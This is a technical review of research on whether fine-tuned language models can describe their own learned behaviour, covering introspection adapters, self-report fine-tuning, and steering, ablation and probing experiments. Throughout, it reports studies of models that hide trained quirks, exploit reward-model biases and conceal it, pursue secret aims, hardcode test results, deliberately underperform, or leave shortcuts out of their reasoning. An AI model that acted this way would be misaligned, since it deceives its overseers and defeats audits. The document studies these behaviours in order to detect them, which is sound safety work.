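This is a good example of training that changes what a model says about its conduct while the conduct changes in the opposite direction, but written reasoning is only partly comparable to a self-report. A self-report answers a direct question in a new conversation and usually describes a general tendency. Written reasoning accompanies a single task, the text contains evidence of the shortcut, and nobody has asked the model whether it is cheating. A model that leaves the shortcut out of its reasoning also hasn't denied taking it.

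A model's written reasoning can also be part of how it produces the behavior. A model may plan a shortcut by writing about it, so training that changes the text could affect what the model can do. Questionnaire answers given in a separate conversation play no part in how the model does the task.

The reasoning may not have been a full account even before this training. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Conmy (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The cause was probably a bias toward yes, which the arguments never mentioned. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% in one production model but was 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

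Researchers could use the Google run to test self-report by asking copies of the model from the start and end of training, each in a new conversation, how often they take shortcuts. If the later copy gave a lower figure, the effect on the model's reasoning would have spread to its self-description. If it gave a higher figure, the model would still be able to report a habit that it had learned not to mention while working.

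## Weaker models, and reports that appear after extra training

A fine-tuned model that doesn't report its changed behavior may have no usable information about it. It may also have the information but be unable to put it into words, or be able to report it but give a different answer because training or an instruction favors that answer. In all three cases, an observer sees the same thing, a change in behavior without a change in self-report.

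| Reason for the missing report | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model has no usable information | Classifiers can't find the behavior in its activations, and neither new questions nor training on other behaviors brings out a correct report |
| It has the information but can't put it into words | Classifiers can find the behavior, or the model can pick it from a list, but it fails to describe it even when nothing discourages an honest answer |
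| It withholds the report | It described the behavior before some training or instruction discouraged this, or does so once the pressure is gone |

A model that gambles must contain whatever makes it gamble, but that information is usable for self-report only if it reaches the computation that answers questions about the model. A lack of usable information is the hardest reason to establish, because a new method may succeed where every earlier one failed.

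### Reports that models withhold

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models to test methods of finding hidden behaviors. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behavior from conversations that demonstrated it, and the others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. A correct report from a model trained on the documents doesn't count as behavioral self-awareness, because its training data described the behavior.

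After this training, the models often reported their trained behavior when asked. This would make an audit too easy, so the researchers trained the models not to report it. They collected questions that had produced such reports, used another model to remove the revealing parts of the answers, and trained on the edited versions. For half of the models, they also trained against the unedited answers. The reports became much rarer, especially in that half, but every model still showed its behavior more strongly than the original Llama did.

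The earlier confessions are good evidence of withholding, but they don't prove that each model could still give the report after the second round of training, which may have damaged whatever produced it. Concealed information can sometimes be recovered, however. *Split Personality Training* (2026) added an honest persona to a model that exploited flaws in the system scoring its answers and had learned to hide this. With the persona active in an otherwise empty conversation, the model often admitted to exploiting the flaws and listed specific exploits, although nobody had trained it to do so.

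In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) got GPT-4.1 to stop concealing things by training it on basic school facts. They wrote 385 questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, which made 770 examples. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model is trained to reply honestly. They call this method self-report fine-tuning. The model learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

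They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden aim, such as booking every flight with American Airlines even though it cost far more, and told it to keep the aim secret. Afterwards they questioned it. They scored the answers with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of admissions that were true and R is the share of hidden aims that the model admitted to having. Ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted to one, so its score was 0. After the fine-tuning, the average score was 0.98, and the model almost never confessed to a hidden aim that it didn't have. Further questions brought out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

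These hidden aims came from plainly worded instructions in the system prompt, not from training, so neither missing information nor a lack of words could explain the model's failure to report them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not help a model that learned its aim from examples and can't describe it. In one variation, ordinary GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks and the fine-tuned model answered questions about the resulting transcripts. The fine-tuned model did less well than when it had carried out the tasks itself, but still far better than ordinary GPT-4.1, so a model evidently didn't need to have pursued the aim to report it.

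The training may also have worked partly by making the model less obedient to its system prompt. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before the fine-tuning and 61% after. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because when they trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the wrong answers as context, later questioning brought out no details. Learning to admit its own mistakes seems to have mattered more than learning to say "my answer was false".

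### How introspection adapters work

It is harder to get a model to report an aim it learned from examples, because no text in the prompt states the aim. Shenoy and colleagues try to do this with an introspection adapter, a single LoRA adapter that makes many fine-tuned models describe their own behavior.

1. Fine-tune hundreds of copies of one original model, each with its own adapter and its own known behavior. One copy adds errors when asked to fix spelling, another always picks the cheapest home, and another plays down fire risks.
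2. Write a short first-person description of each behavior, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm".
3. Attach a second adapter, the same one for every copy, and train only this shared adapter to make each copy give its own description in reply to general questions.
4. Attach the shared adapter to new fine-tuned copies and ask them about themselves.

Let M be the original model, Δᵢ the adapter that gives copy i its behavior, and A the shared adapter. Training minimizes

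L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

where x is a question, y is the correct description for copy i, and the average runs over copies and questions. Suppose 600 copies receive the same question and A makes all of them answer alike. The best it can do is to give each of the 600 descriptions a probability of 1/600, for an average loss of log 600, or about 6.4. To do better, the answer has to depend on Δᵢ, because nothing else differs between the copies.

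An adapter trained this way still invents behaviors, so a second stage teaches it to prefer accurate reports. The researchers hold back 10% of the behaviors, collect the adapter's reports on those copies, and have another model score each report from 1 to 10. They then form pairs in which the better report, y⁺, scores at least 7 and the worse one, y⁻, scores at least 2 points less. Some pairs set the true description against the description of an unrelated behavior. The stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

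−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is the probability the current model assigns to a report, p₀ is the probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the better report gains probability relative to the worse one.

### What the adapter finds in models trained to conceal

On AuditBench, an AI agent questions a model with the help of one auditing tool, then makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads or alters activations.

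The lead may be smaller than this. Sheshadri and colleagues report a success rate of 58.0% for a tool that has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. Success also doesn't require a self-report, since the agent can observe the model's behavior. Using only ordinary conversation, their agent succeeded 35.5% of the time and reliably detected behaviors like flattery that appear in almost any chat.

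On a more direct measure, the adapter made 50 of the 56 models describe their behavior correctly at least once. One correct answer among many is a lenient standard, but these models had been trained specifically not to describe their behavior correctly.

The adapter worked less well on a model whose many behaviors served one purpose. This model had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model (a system that scores answers during training) and to conceal this. Over 100 questions, it admitted to 16 of the 52 with the adapter and 2 without it. It never stated its central aim, which was to get high scores from the reward model, though a reader might infer it from the 16 admissions. The model may have left out the aim because each copy in the adapter's training had only one behavior to report and no common purpose to infer.

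False alarms are a bigger problem for auditors. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original model, many of the behaviors the model reported were made up from the adapter's training data. They also tried a version of the adapter on two models that a UK government team had trained to deliberately underperform on tests. These models claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform. Most of the two models' claims didn't match what they do. The claims instead copied the form of the adapter's training examples, in which a model answers badly unless the user gives a password.

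### What the size comparison shows about weaker models

To compare model sizes, Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters, using the same five categories of behavior and no preference stage. They tested each adapter on copies of its model with new behaviors from those categories.

| Model size | Correct descriptions without the adapter | Correct descriptions with it |
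|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Under 10% | 37.7% |
| 14 billion | Under 10% | 77.3% |

Without the adapter, the larger models were no better than the smaller ones at describing themselves. With it, even the smallest model was right 37.7% of the time, so its failure without the adapter can't have been due entirely to a lack of information. This figure is a lower limit on what the model contains, because a better adapter might bring out more.

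These figures cover familiar kinds of behavior. On AuditBench, adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model produced correct descriptions 1.9% of the time after training on one category and 10.0% after training on five. Adding two more categories didn't help. Without extra training, the evidence on size is mixed. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear difference between larger and smaller released models, but Atkinson and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning on preferences, larger Qwen3 models described the weights behind their choices more accurately than smaller ones.

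How accurately a model reports what it has learned can depend as much on where it stores that learning as on its size. Atkinson and colleagues then trained these models, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to choose according to random weights. At every size, the models' choices closely matched the intended weights, with a correlation of about 0.9. Only the largest model began to report the weights with any accuracy. But when the researchers trained adapters on just the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became much more accurate, and its choices still matched the weights well.

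The 14-billion-parameter model was therefore not too small to report its weights. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the machinery for putting preferences into words already exists in the network and can use them only if they are stored early enough. The largest model's temporary failure also looks like a problem of access. When it could write out its reasoning before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse seen in its direct answers. (This was a single run, and the model may have used the reasoning to work out what it would choose.)

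The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave reports that correlated negatively with the weights behind their choices. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this. If the reports contained no information about the weights, the correlation should be near zero, so perhaps some information reached the reports with the wrong sign.

Small models can also succeed at a different kind of self-report. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested whether models could detect a concept that researchers had injected into their activations. All the models with more than 1 billion parameters did better than chance. On a harder set of concepts, accuracy at comparing the strength of injections rose from about 85% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to about 95% for one with 26 billion. But a model can notice a disturbance without knowing anything about its own habits. Singh and colleagues found that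 models often mistake an odd instruction in the prompt for an injected thought, which suggests that they detect something unusual rather than the injection itself.

### Other reasons why a weak model may seem to lack self-knowledge

A weak model may not have learned the behavior properly. Some of the copies used to train introspection adapters never showed their intended behavior in tests, particularly the 14-billion-parameter Qwen copies with rare quirks. If such a copy doesn't mention the behavior, its self-report may be accurate, but the test will count it as a failure. Leaving these copies out of the adapter's training made no clear difference to the results. A fair comparison of model sizes would still include only copies that show the behavior about equally often and were trained with the same settings. The GPT-4.1 study, by contrast, trained its smallest model at a much lower learning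 rate.

The model may also misunderstand the question. It could easily take "What topic were you trained on?" to be about its original training on general text. Researchers can check this by describing the behavior in the prompt and asking the same question. If the model still answers wrongly, it has failed at something simpler than self-knowledge. Yes/no questions may help. When Shenoy and colleagues included them in the adapter's training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could say with more than 90% accuracy whether it had a given behavior.

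Finally, a small model may lack the concept it needs to describe its own behavior. For example, it can learn to get certain test questions wrong without having the concept of deliberate underperformance. One could test this by showing it transcripts of another model behaving this way and asking what that model is doing. If it can't tell, its failure to describe its own behavior isn't evidence of a special difficulty with self-report. The same doubts apply to the small models that couldn't name their triggers even after reversed training.

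### Does the training open a route or build one?

Extra training could reveal an existing connection between behavior and self-report, or it could create one. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants correct descriptions. But if the adapter creates the connection, a correct report with the adapter attached doesn't show that the behavior and the report shared a pathway in the model before the extra training.

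Shenoy and colleagues believe that the adapter mostly brings out an ability that the model already has. One reason is how little training it takes. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Even a single constant vector, added at one layer, made correct reports 2.38 times as common as they were with no adapter. The vector is the same for every copy, so it can't contain the information that one copy talks about tidal pools and another adds errors to spelling. That has to come from the copy itself. (A vector could also raise the score somewhat by making every copy mention common kinds of quirk, some of which would be right by luck.)

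They also examined one copy that had learned to add hazard warnings to its sentences, using the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer directly into word probabilities. When they asked the copy about itself without the small adapter, words related to warnings and protective gear became likely in the middle layers but less likely before the final ones. With the adapter, these words stayed likely to the end, and the model mentioned them. This is what one would expect if the model had the information but couldn't put it into words, though it is a single example.

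The researchers also tested whether an adapter can report a behavior that the original model already had. They took one model that gives Anthropic's staff only positive feedback and another that fakes solutions to impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected test results. They used each as the starting point for a new set of copies and trained an adapter on those copies' other behaviors.

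| When the model acquired the behavior | Answers that describe it correctly |
|---|---|
| Before the adapter's training, with no adapter attached | 0% |
| Before the adapter's training, with the adapter | 8–10% |
| After the adapter's training, with the adapter | 22–26% |

If the adapter had learned only to describe how a copy differs from the original model, it should have missed a behavior that all the copies shared. The desired answers in its training also never mentioned that behavior, so training somewhat discouraged the adapter from reporting it. The 8–10% rate suggests that it learned something more general. The higher rate for newly added behaviors suggests that it also relies on differences from the original.

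This result needs a better control. The 0% comes from models without an adapter, which rarely claim any quirk, while models with an adapter claim many. The grading is also lenient, because a description counts as correct if it names the same general kind of behavior. Attaching the adapters to models without these two behaviors would show how often such models describe the behaviors by chance. That rate would probably be low, because the behaviors are fairly specific, but the argument works only if it is well below 8%.

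Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, give the best reason to think that training can build a new route from a model's internal values to its reports. They trained small models to report an internal value, such as the activation of a particular neuron at a particular word. After ordinary training on correct reports, the models' reports closely followed the real values. But when the researchers replaced the value of a late-layer neuron while the model was running, the reports usually did not change to match. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals that normally go with it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Training on replaced values largely fixed the problem.

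Introspection adapters also learn from correct reports, without replaced values, so they could have the same weakness. Fine-tuning on unsafe fire advice may leave traces in a model's activations that play no part in causing that advice, and an adapter could learn to turn those traces into a description. The comparison isn't exact, because language models often describe habits like giving bad safety advice but have no ordinary reason to talk about their neurons. Shenoy and colleagues did not test whether changing the internal cause of a behavior would change the adapter's report of it.

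Singh and colleagues raise a similar worry, that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general ability. This seems true of an earlier version of the method, in which Goel and colleagues trained one adapter to name a model's hidden topic and another to give the headline behind the news stories on which a model had trained. Each adapter worked well on its own task but was nearly useless on the other. The newer adapters work on a much wider range of models, which is some evidence for a more general ability. But their reports still depend heavily on the kinds of behavior in their training data. Adding harmless personas to an adapter's training set lowered its rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, probably because it became less likely to report anything harmful.

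The small adapters make it unlikely that training builds the whole mechanism for self-report from scratch, since a single vector can do little more than switch on an ability the copy already has. The source of the rest of the full adapter's performance is less clear, and some of it could well come from a newly learned way of reading the traces that fine-tuning leaves.

### Side effects that nobody implanted

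In all these adapter tests, researchers had deliberately put the behavior into the model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, August 2026) tested the method on changes that may be accidental. It used 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Most developers had presumably trained them for purposes unrelated to safety.

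The researchers gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and had another model score each response for compliance from 1 to 5. For each category, ΔB is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original's. They then trained adapters to make each model report whether it had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same.

They also designed a new kind of adapter. If Wx is the output of an original layer and Δh is what fine-tuning adds to it, an ordinary introspection adapter produces

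Wx + Δh + BAx

where A and B are the adapter's own matrices. The new one produces

Wx + B[A₁N(Wx); A₂N(Δh)]

where N rescales its input and the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. It therefore processes the effect of fine-tuning separately from the original model's output. The table gives the share of correct answers for models that the adapters had not seen in training.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
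|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model with no adapter | 13% | 22% | 29% | 32% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 65% | 48% | 54% | 51% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 66% | 45% | 51% | 47% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 72% | 47% | 53% | 44% |
| New adapter | 73% | 56% | 61% | 52% |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Both adapters did far better, but always giving the most common answer is a harder baseline to beat. In new categories, the ordinary adapter fell below that baseline by 1 point for Qwen and 7 points for Gemma, while the new adapter beat it by 8 points for Qwen and 1 point for Gemma. For Qwen, the new adapter also did much better on a score that weights rare and common answers equally (43.5 against 21.7), so it wasn't just repeating the most common answer.

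The adapters were more consistently good at describing the changes in their own words. In every test, their reports were clearly better than those from models without an adapter, and the new adapter's were the best. A classifier can't write such a report, which is the main practical argument for an adapter when both judge the direction of a change about equally well.

It is debatable whether the new adapter produces a self-report. The ordinary adapter leaves Δh in place, so the fine-tuning still acts on the model while it answers. The new one replaces Δh with a processed version, so the model giving the report is not quite the model whose behavior it describes. When Yoshida and colleagues added Δh back for Qwen, performance on the hardest test fell from 32.5 to 26.6, although the results varied a lot between runs. Some of the new adapter's accuracy may come from giving the model the fine-tuning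 as something to describe rather than letting it act on the model.

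## Steering, ablation and probing experiments

An adapter that gets a model to describe itself also changes the model, so it can't show how behavior and self-report were connected before it was added. Researchers study that connection by reading or altering a fine-tuned model's activations while it runs.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a vector to the activations | The vector is enough to produce an output |
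| Ablation | Remove a component from the activations or weights | The output depends on that component |
| Probing | Train a simple classifier to read a fact from the activations | The information is there to read |

None of these results implies another. Steering a model strongly toward risk may make it gamble even if its gambling without steering has a different cause. A probe may detect something the model never uses, or something merely correlated with the probe's target, as the recipe probes may have detected the cuisine.

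To remove a direction from an activation h, researchers take a vector v of length 1 in that direction and compute

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v is the amount of h that lies along v. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h·v = 3, and subtracting 3v leaves h′ = (0, 4). Later layers can add a component along v again, so researchers often repeat the subtraction at every layer and token.

Removing any direction from a model may do general damage, so an ablation should be compared with removing a random direction. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a model "derailed" in 21 of 50 answers to a test question. Removing a direction fitted to that behavior reduced this to 9. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 answers, but 19 still derailed.

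An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports removing a pain-related direction from models that already showed no distress on neutral prompts, so there was no distress for the removal to stop.

### One vector for choices and self-reports

Wang and colleagues looked for the internal change behind the risky-choice result in Gemma 3 12B. They trained a rank-64 adapter on a single layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Such an adapter could push activations in up to 64 independent directions. The researchers recorded what it added at 20 tokens of a training question and 20 tokens of a passage about Nelson and Trafalgar, then compared every pair of these additions by cosine similarity:

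cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. Its absolute value was close to 1 for almost every pair, so the adapter was pushing along a single line, even on text about a naval chase.

They then dropped the adapter and trained one constant vector on the same choices. It did at least as well as the adapter, both on new gambles and on questions about the model's attitude to risk. This is good evidence for a common cause, and the way they trained the vector makes it stronger. Let g_C be the direction in which a small push most increases the log-odds of gambling, and g_R the same for a risk-seeking self-description. A small training step on choices adds about ηg_C to the vector, where η is the step size. The log-odds of the self-description then change by about

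η(g_C·g_R)

If the two directions were orthogonal, training on choices would leave the self-description alone. It didn't, so at that layer the directions probably overlap. (The calculation is only approximate, partly because the training algorithm rescales each coordinate separately.)

The overlap need not involve self-knowledge. When the researchers converted the safe model's averaged push into words, the closest words included "cautious" and "reduction", and the most distant included "thrilling". This pattern looks like a general shift toward caution.

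How far does the single-vector account extend? *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives results for 18 models. If z is the input to an adapted matrix, μ its average and ΔW the change from fine-tuning, the adapter's output splits into two parts:

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The first part is constant and the second varies with the input. Adapters trained on four traits kept 88% of their effect with only the constant part and 33% with only the varying part. The constant part is therefore nearly enough on its own, but the varying part can replace some of its effect, since the percentages add up to more than 100.

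The choice of weights to train may also matter. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves, for a simplified form of attention, that a rank-1 change to the matrices that write information always shifts activations in a fixed direction. The shift depends on the context when the rank-1 change is instead made to the matrices that determine which tokens to attend to. Wang and colleagues adapted only MLPs, so their method may have favored a constant shift.

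### Do choices and self-reports use the same layers?

In their first write-up, *Interim Research Report*, the Gemma researchers looked for a separate "awareness mechanism". They used four sets of ten questions: questions about the model's attitude to risk, the same questions without the word "you", risky choices in a new format, and choices like those in training. They added the layer-22 vector at each of the model's 48 layers in turn and recorded how far the answers shifted.

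All four sets responded at roughly the same layers. The questions about the model may have responded slightly later than the training-style choices, but so did the questions without "you" and the choices in a new format. The researchers took this as evidence that self-report and choice don't happen in different places.

A commenter objected that fine-tuning might change both the tendency and, to a lesser extent, the model's awareness of it, and that one vector could carry both changes. The effect was indeed smaller on the questions about the model. Removing "you" also proves little, since "which is better, safety or risk?" still seems to ask for a general preference. The person who replied agreed that the evidence wasn't conclusive, but pointed out that the effect sizes aren't comparable because the questions differ.

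The layer comparison is also rather coarse. A vector added at one layer carries forward to later ones, so the test mostly shows how early the vector has to be added to have an effect. Even if the vector affects choice and self-report at similar depths, the model could process it differently for each, and self-report could still involve an extra step.

### How a constant vector can produce triggered behavior

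Wang and colleagues also trained a constant vector on the backdoor version of the task. They added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, but the model gambled only when the trigger was present.

Attention offers an explanation. The last token's activation h produces a query, Qh, where Q is a matrix of weights. The model compares the query with a key, k, from each token in the prompt and copies more information from tokens whose keys match it. Adding a vector x changes the match with a given key from Qh·k to

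Q(h + x)·k = Qh·k + Qx·k

If Qx matches the trigger's key, the last token will copy more from the trigger. If the copied information happens to point toward risk, the model gambles. Without a trigger in the prompt, the changed query has no trigger key to match.

To test this, the researchers restored the original model's queries at the last token. When they did so at all layers, the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show what the model copies from the trigger. But it shows how a change from fine-tuning can be present during a self-report question without affecting the answer, which may partly explain why these models failed to report their backdoors. It also limits the earlier calculation in which one vector shifted every persona's answer equally, because that calculation assumed that the answer depended linearly on the activations, and attention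 isn't linear.

### The rank-1 adapter study

Bozoukov and colleagues extended the single-vector result to insecure code and the game Make Me Say. They started from a rank-1 adapter in one layer, then replaced it with a constant vector, either extracted from the adapter's effect on the activations or trained directly. Each score is the share of answers consistent with the training.

| What they added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Target word "ring" | Target word "spring" |
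|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The match between adapter and vector is less surprising here than in Gemma 3 12B, because a rank-1 adapter can change activations only along one line where it acts. Replacing it with a fixed vector therefore mainly tests whether the size of that change has to vary, and apparently it hardly does.

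Every score for the vectors comes from self-report questions, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", although the paper describes the vectors as recovering the "full behavioral effect". The scores don't measure whether the vectors also make the model write insecure code, which they may well do, especially the vector trained directly on the desired completions.

The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that models represent self-awareness separately in different domains. The researchers trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky choices and another on insecure code, then compared the resulting directions. The cosine similarities were 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01 between directions found by the same method, and ranged from −0.27 to 0.19 between directions found by different methods.

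They then removed the code direction from the risk vectors and steered with the remainder. The risk self-reports still scored between 0.92 and 1.00. With the risk direction removed from the code vectors, the code self-reports scored between 0.82 and 0.87. But these tests were very unlikely to fail, because if two vectors have cosine similarity c, removing one from the other leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of its length. Even at c = −0.27, that is 96%.

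Swapping the vectors between the two sets of questions was a better test. Risk vectors scored only 0.18–0.22 on the code questions, and code vectors scored only 0.10–0.11 on the risk questions. So there doesn't seem to be one general mechanism that makes a model report whatever it has learned.

These experiments don't test whether behavior and self-report separate within a domain. To test that, the researchers would have had to remove the risk direction from a risk-taking model's activations, then check whether the model still gambled and whether it still called itself a risk-taker.

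### The directions for harm and self-rating

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* compares behavior with self-report in fine-tuned models. For each of the six harmful Qwen models, Weckauff and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer. They then subtracted the mean for harmless answers from the mean for harmful ones to get a harm direction. They found a self-rating direction in the same way, using answers that rated the model as aligned or misaligned.

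The harm and self-rating directions were nearly orthogonal in every model. On the task they were trained on, probes scored between about 0.75 and 0.95 for harm and above 0.9 for self-rating from layer 8 onward, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on one task didn't work reliably on the other. The researchers use these results to explain why some harmful models identify with the aligned AI system.

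However, the directions were also nearly orthogonal in the financial, sports and medical models, which identified with the misaligned system, so near-orthogonality can't explain the difference between the two groups. The harm directions don't separate the groups cleanly either, since the medical model's direction had a similarity of 0.70–0.72 with those of the legal and security models.

One should also expect near-orthogonality by default. The cosine similarity between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Activations in this Qwen model have 5,120 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.014. Real activations aren't spread evenly over these dimensions, but unrelated measurements will still tend to give directions with little overlap.

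Here the measurements differed in almost every respect. The harm answers were ordinary replies to questions, while most of the self-ratings were just a word, a number or a point on a scale. Because the researchers averaged over the answer's tokens, the self-rating probe may only have detected which word or number the model wrote. That would explain why it did so well from such an early layer.

Two vectors can have low similarity and still do the same job. When Wang and colleagues retrained a vector for the same mathematical function with new random seeds, the resulting vectors had low similarity to one another. Changes along dissimilar vectors can also have a common cause. Suppose v₁ affects behavior, v₂ affects self-report, and v₁·v₂ = 0. If fine-tuning adds s(v₁ + v₂), a single signal s changes both behavior and self-report.

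Weckauff and colleagues only read the activations and didn't add or remove either direction. If adding the harm direction while a model rated itself didn't change the rating, that would be much stronger evidence of a dissociation than the angle between the two directions.

### Vectors that change only one output

Kocielnik and colleagues did make such interventions, in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned to take risks. They measured behavior with a card-turning game and a balloon-pumping game, and self-report with two questionnaires. An effect counted only if it was clearly larger than the effects of random vectors. The table shows how many combinations of vector, model and test met this criterion.

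| Source of the vector | Changed behavior | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers and personality profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Typically no more than random vectors |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

The instructions' effect on behavior came mostly from cues about quantity, which weakens the case for treating them as an exception. After the researchers removed directions for things like "choose a large number", the vectors kept only 32% of that effect.

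Vectors that changed behavior were nearly orthogonal to those that changed self-report. Adding one vector of each kind moved behavior and self-report in the same direction in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report vector instead moved reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model.

The vectors from the models' own choices were very narrow, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the Gemma result, where one vector changed both. They kept just 7% of their effect when the researchers moved them between the card game and the balloon game. A vector that transfers so poorly between two games of chance hardly represents a general taste for risk, so there is no reason to expect a questionnaire to detect its effect. The Gemma vector came from training on many different situations, which favors a direction with broad effects.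 Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a link that is weak in the original model.

### The crossed ablation experiment

To come closest to settling whether behavior and self-report depend on the same mechanism, researchers would start with a model that both gambles and calls itself a risk-taker after fine-tuning. They would find one direction from its activations just before it chooses and another from its activations just before it describes itself. They would then remove each direction separately and measure both the model's choices and its self-descriptions.

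| Direction removed | If there is a shared pathway | If the routes are separate |
|---|---|---|
| The one found during choices | Gambling and self-rating both fall | Only gambling falls |
| The one found during self-reports | Gambling and self-rating both fall | Only self-rating falls |
| A random one | Neither changes | Neither changes |

The effect of removing a direction can depend on the layer. If one signal feeds two readouts that split at layer 30, removing a direction before that layer could lower both outputs, while removing one after it could lower only one output. A result from late layers alone could therefore make a common cause look like separate routes, so researchers should repeat the removal at different depths.

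Setting the component along v to zero may also go too far, because the original model probably had some leaning toward or away from risk. To undo only the fine-tuning, researchers could use

h′ = h − (h·v − m)v

where m is the original model's average value of h·v on the same kind of prompt. They would also need to check that the model still answers unrelated questions about itself normally. If it doesn't, a lower self-rating may only mean that the removal damaged its ability to answer.

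Removing one direction may not be enough, since others can produce the same effect. In a related test, Kocielnik and colleagues took the vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers and removed what they shared with other kinds of self-report vector. Removing the overlap with one kind at a time left an average of 72% of the effect on self-report, while removing the overlap with all of them together left 7%.

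A model that already shows a dissociation is poorly suited to the full experiment. If it gambles but calls itself cautious, ablation has no risk-seeking self-report to remove. Researchers could instead strengthen the direction behind its gambling while it describes itself and see whether the description changes. The adapter in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* does something similar by keeping a behavior's direction active during self-report.

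Kutsyk and Zieliński tested that method at five points in the training of a model that learned to answer in French after a trigger. They measured the trigger's effect as the increase it caused in a French-language score that runs from 0 to 1. When the increase was 0.26 or less, the adapter produced a correct report on at most 8% of prompts. Once the increase reached 0.70, the adapter did so on more than 50%. The report therefore depends on how well the model has learned the behavior. But each adapter needed its own training, so this doesn't show that the direction affects self-report without a trained adapter.

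### The closest experiment on a fine-tuned behavior

Nobody seems to have removed single directions from a fine-tuned model and measured both its choices and its self-reports. Atkinson and colleagues came closest, using two checkpoints (saved copies) of the Qwen3 model whose self-reports became accurate later in training than its choices did.

The researchers first removed the adapter layer by layer, starting from either end of the network, and measured the model's choices and reports. The removals took effect five or six layers earlier in the network for the later checkpoint than for the first. Further training seems to have moved information about preferences to earlier layers, which fits the researchers' idea that a model can report only what it stores early enough. Training only the later layers of a smaller Qwen3 model never produced accurate reports, which also fits this idea.

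Next they trained small adapters on top of each checkpoint, one for each new character. This gave 32 matched pairs of models that all chose well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of a small adapter contributed to choices and to reports, then compared the two sets of estimates.

| | Accurate reports | Inaccurate reports |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity between the two sets of estimates | 0.34 | 0.08 |
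| Most important layer for choices | 38 | 49 |
| Most important layer for reports | 38 | 38 |

These are estimates, so the researchers checked them with a crossed intervention. They ranked a small adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect. In those models, the matrices that matter most for choosing also produce much of the adapter's effect on reporting, and vice versa.

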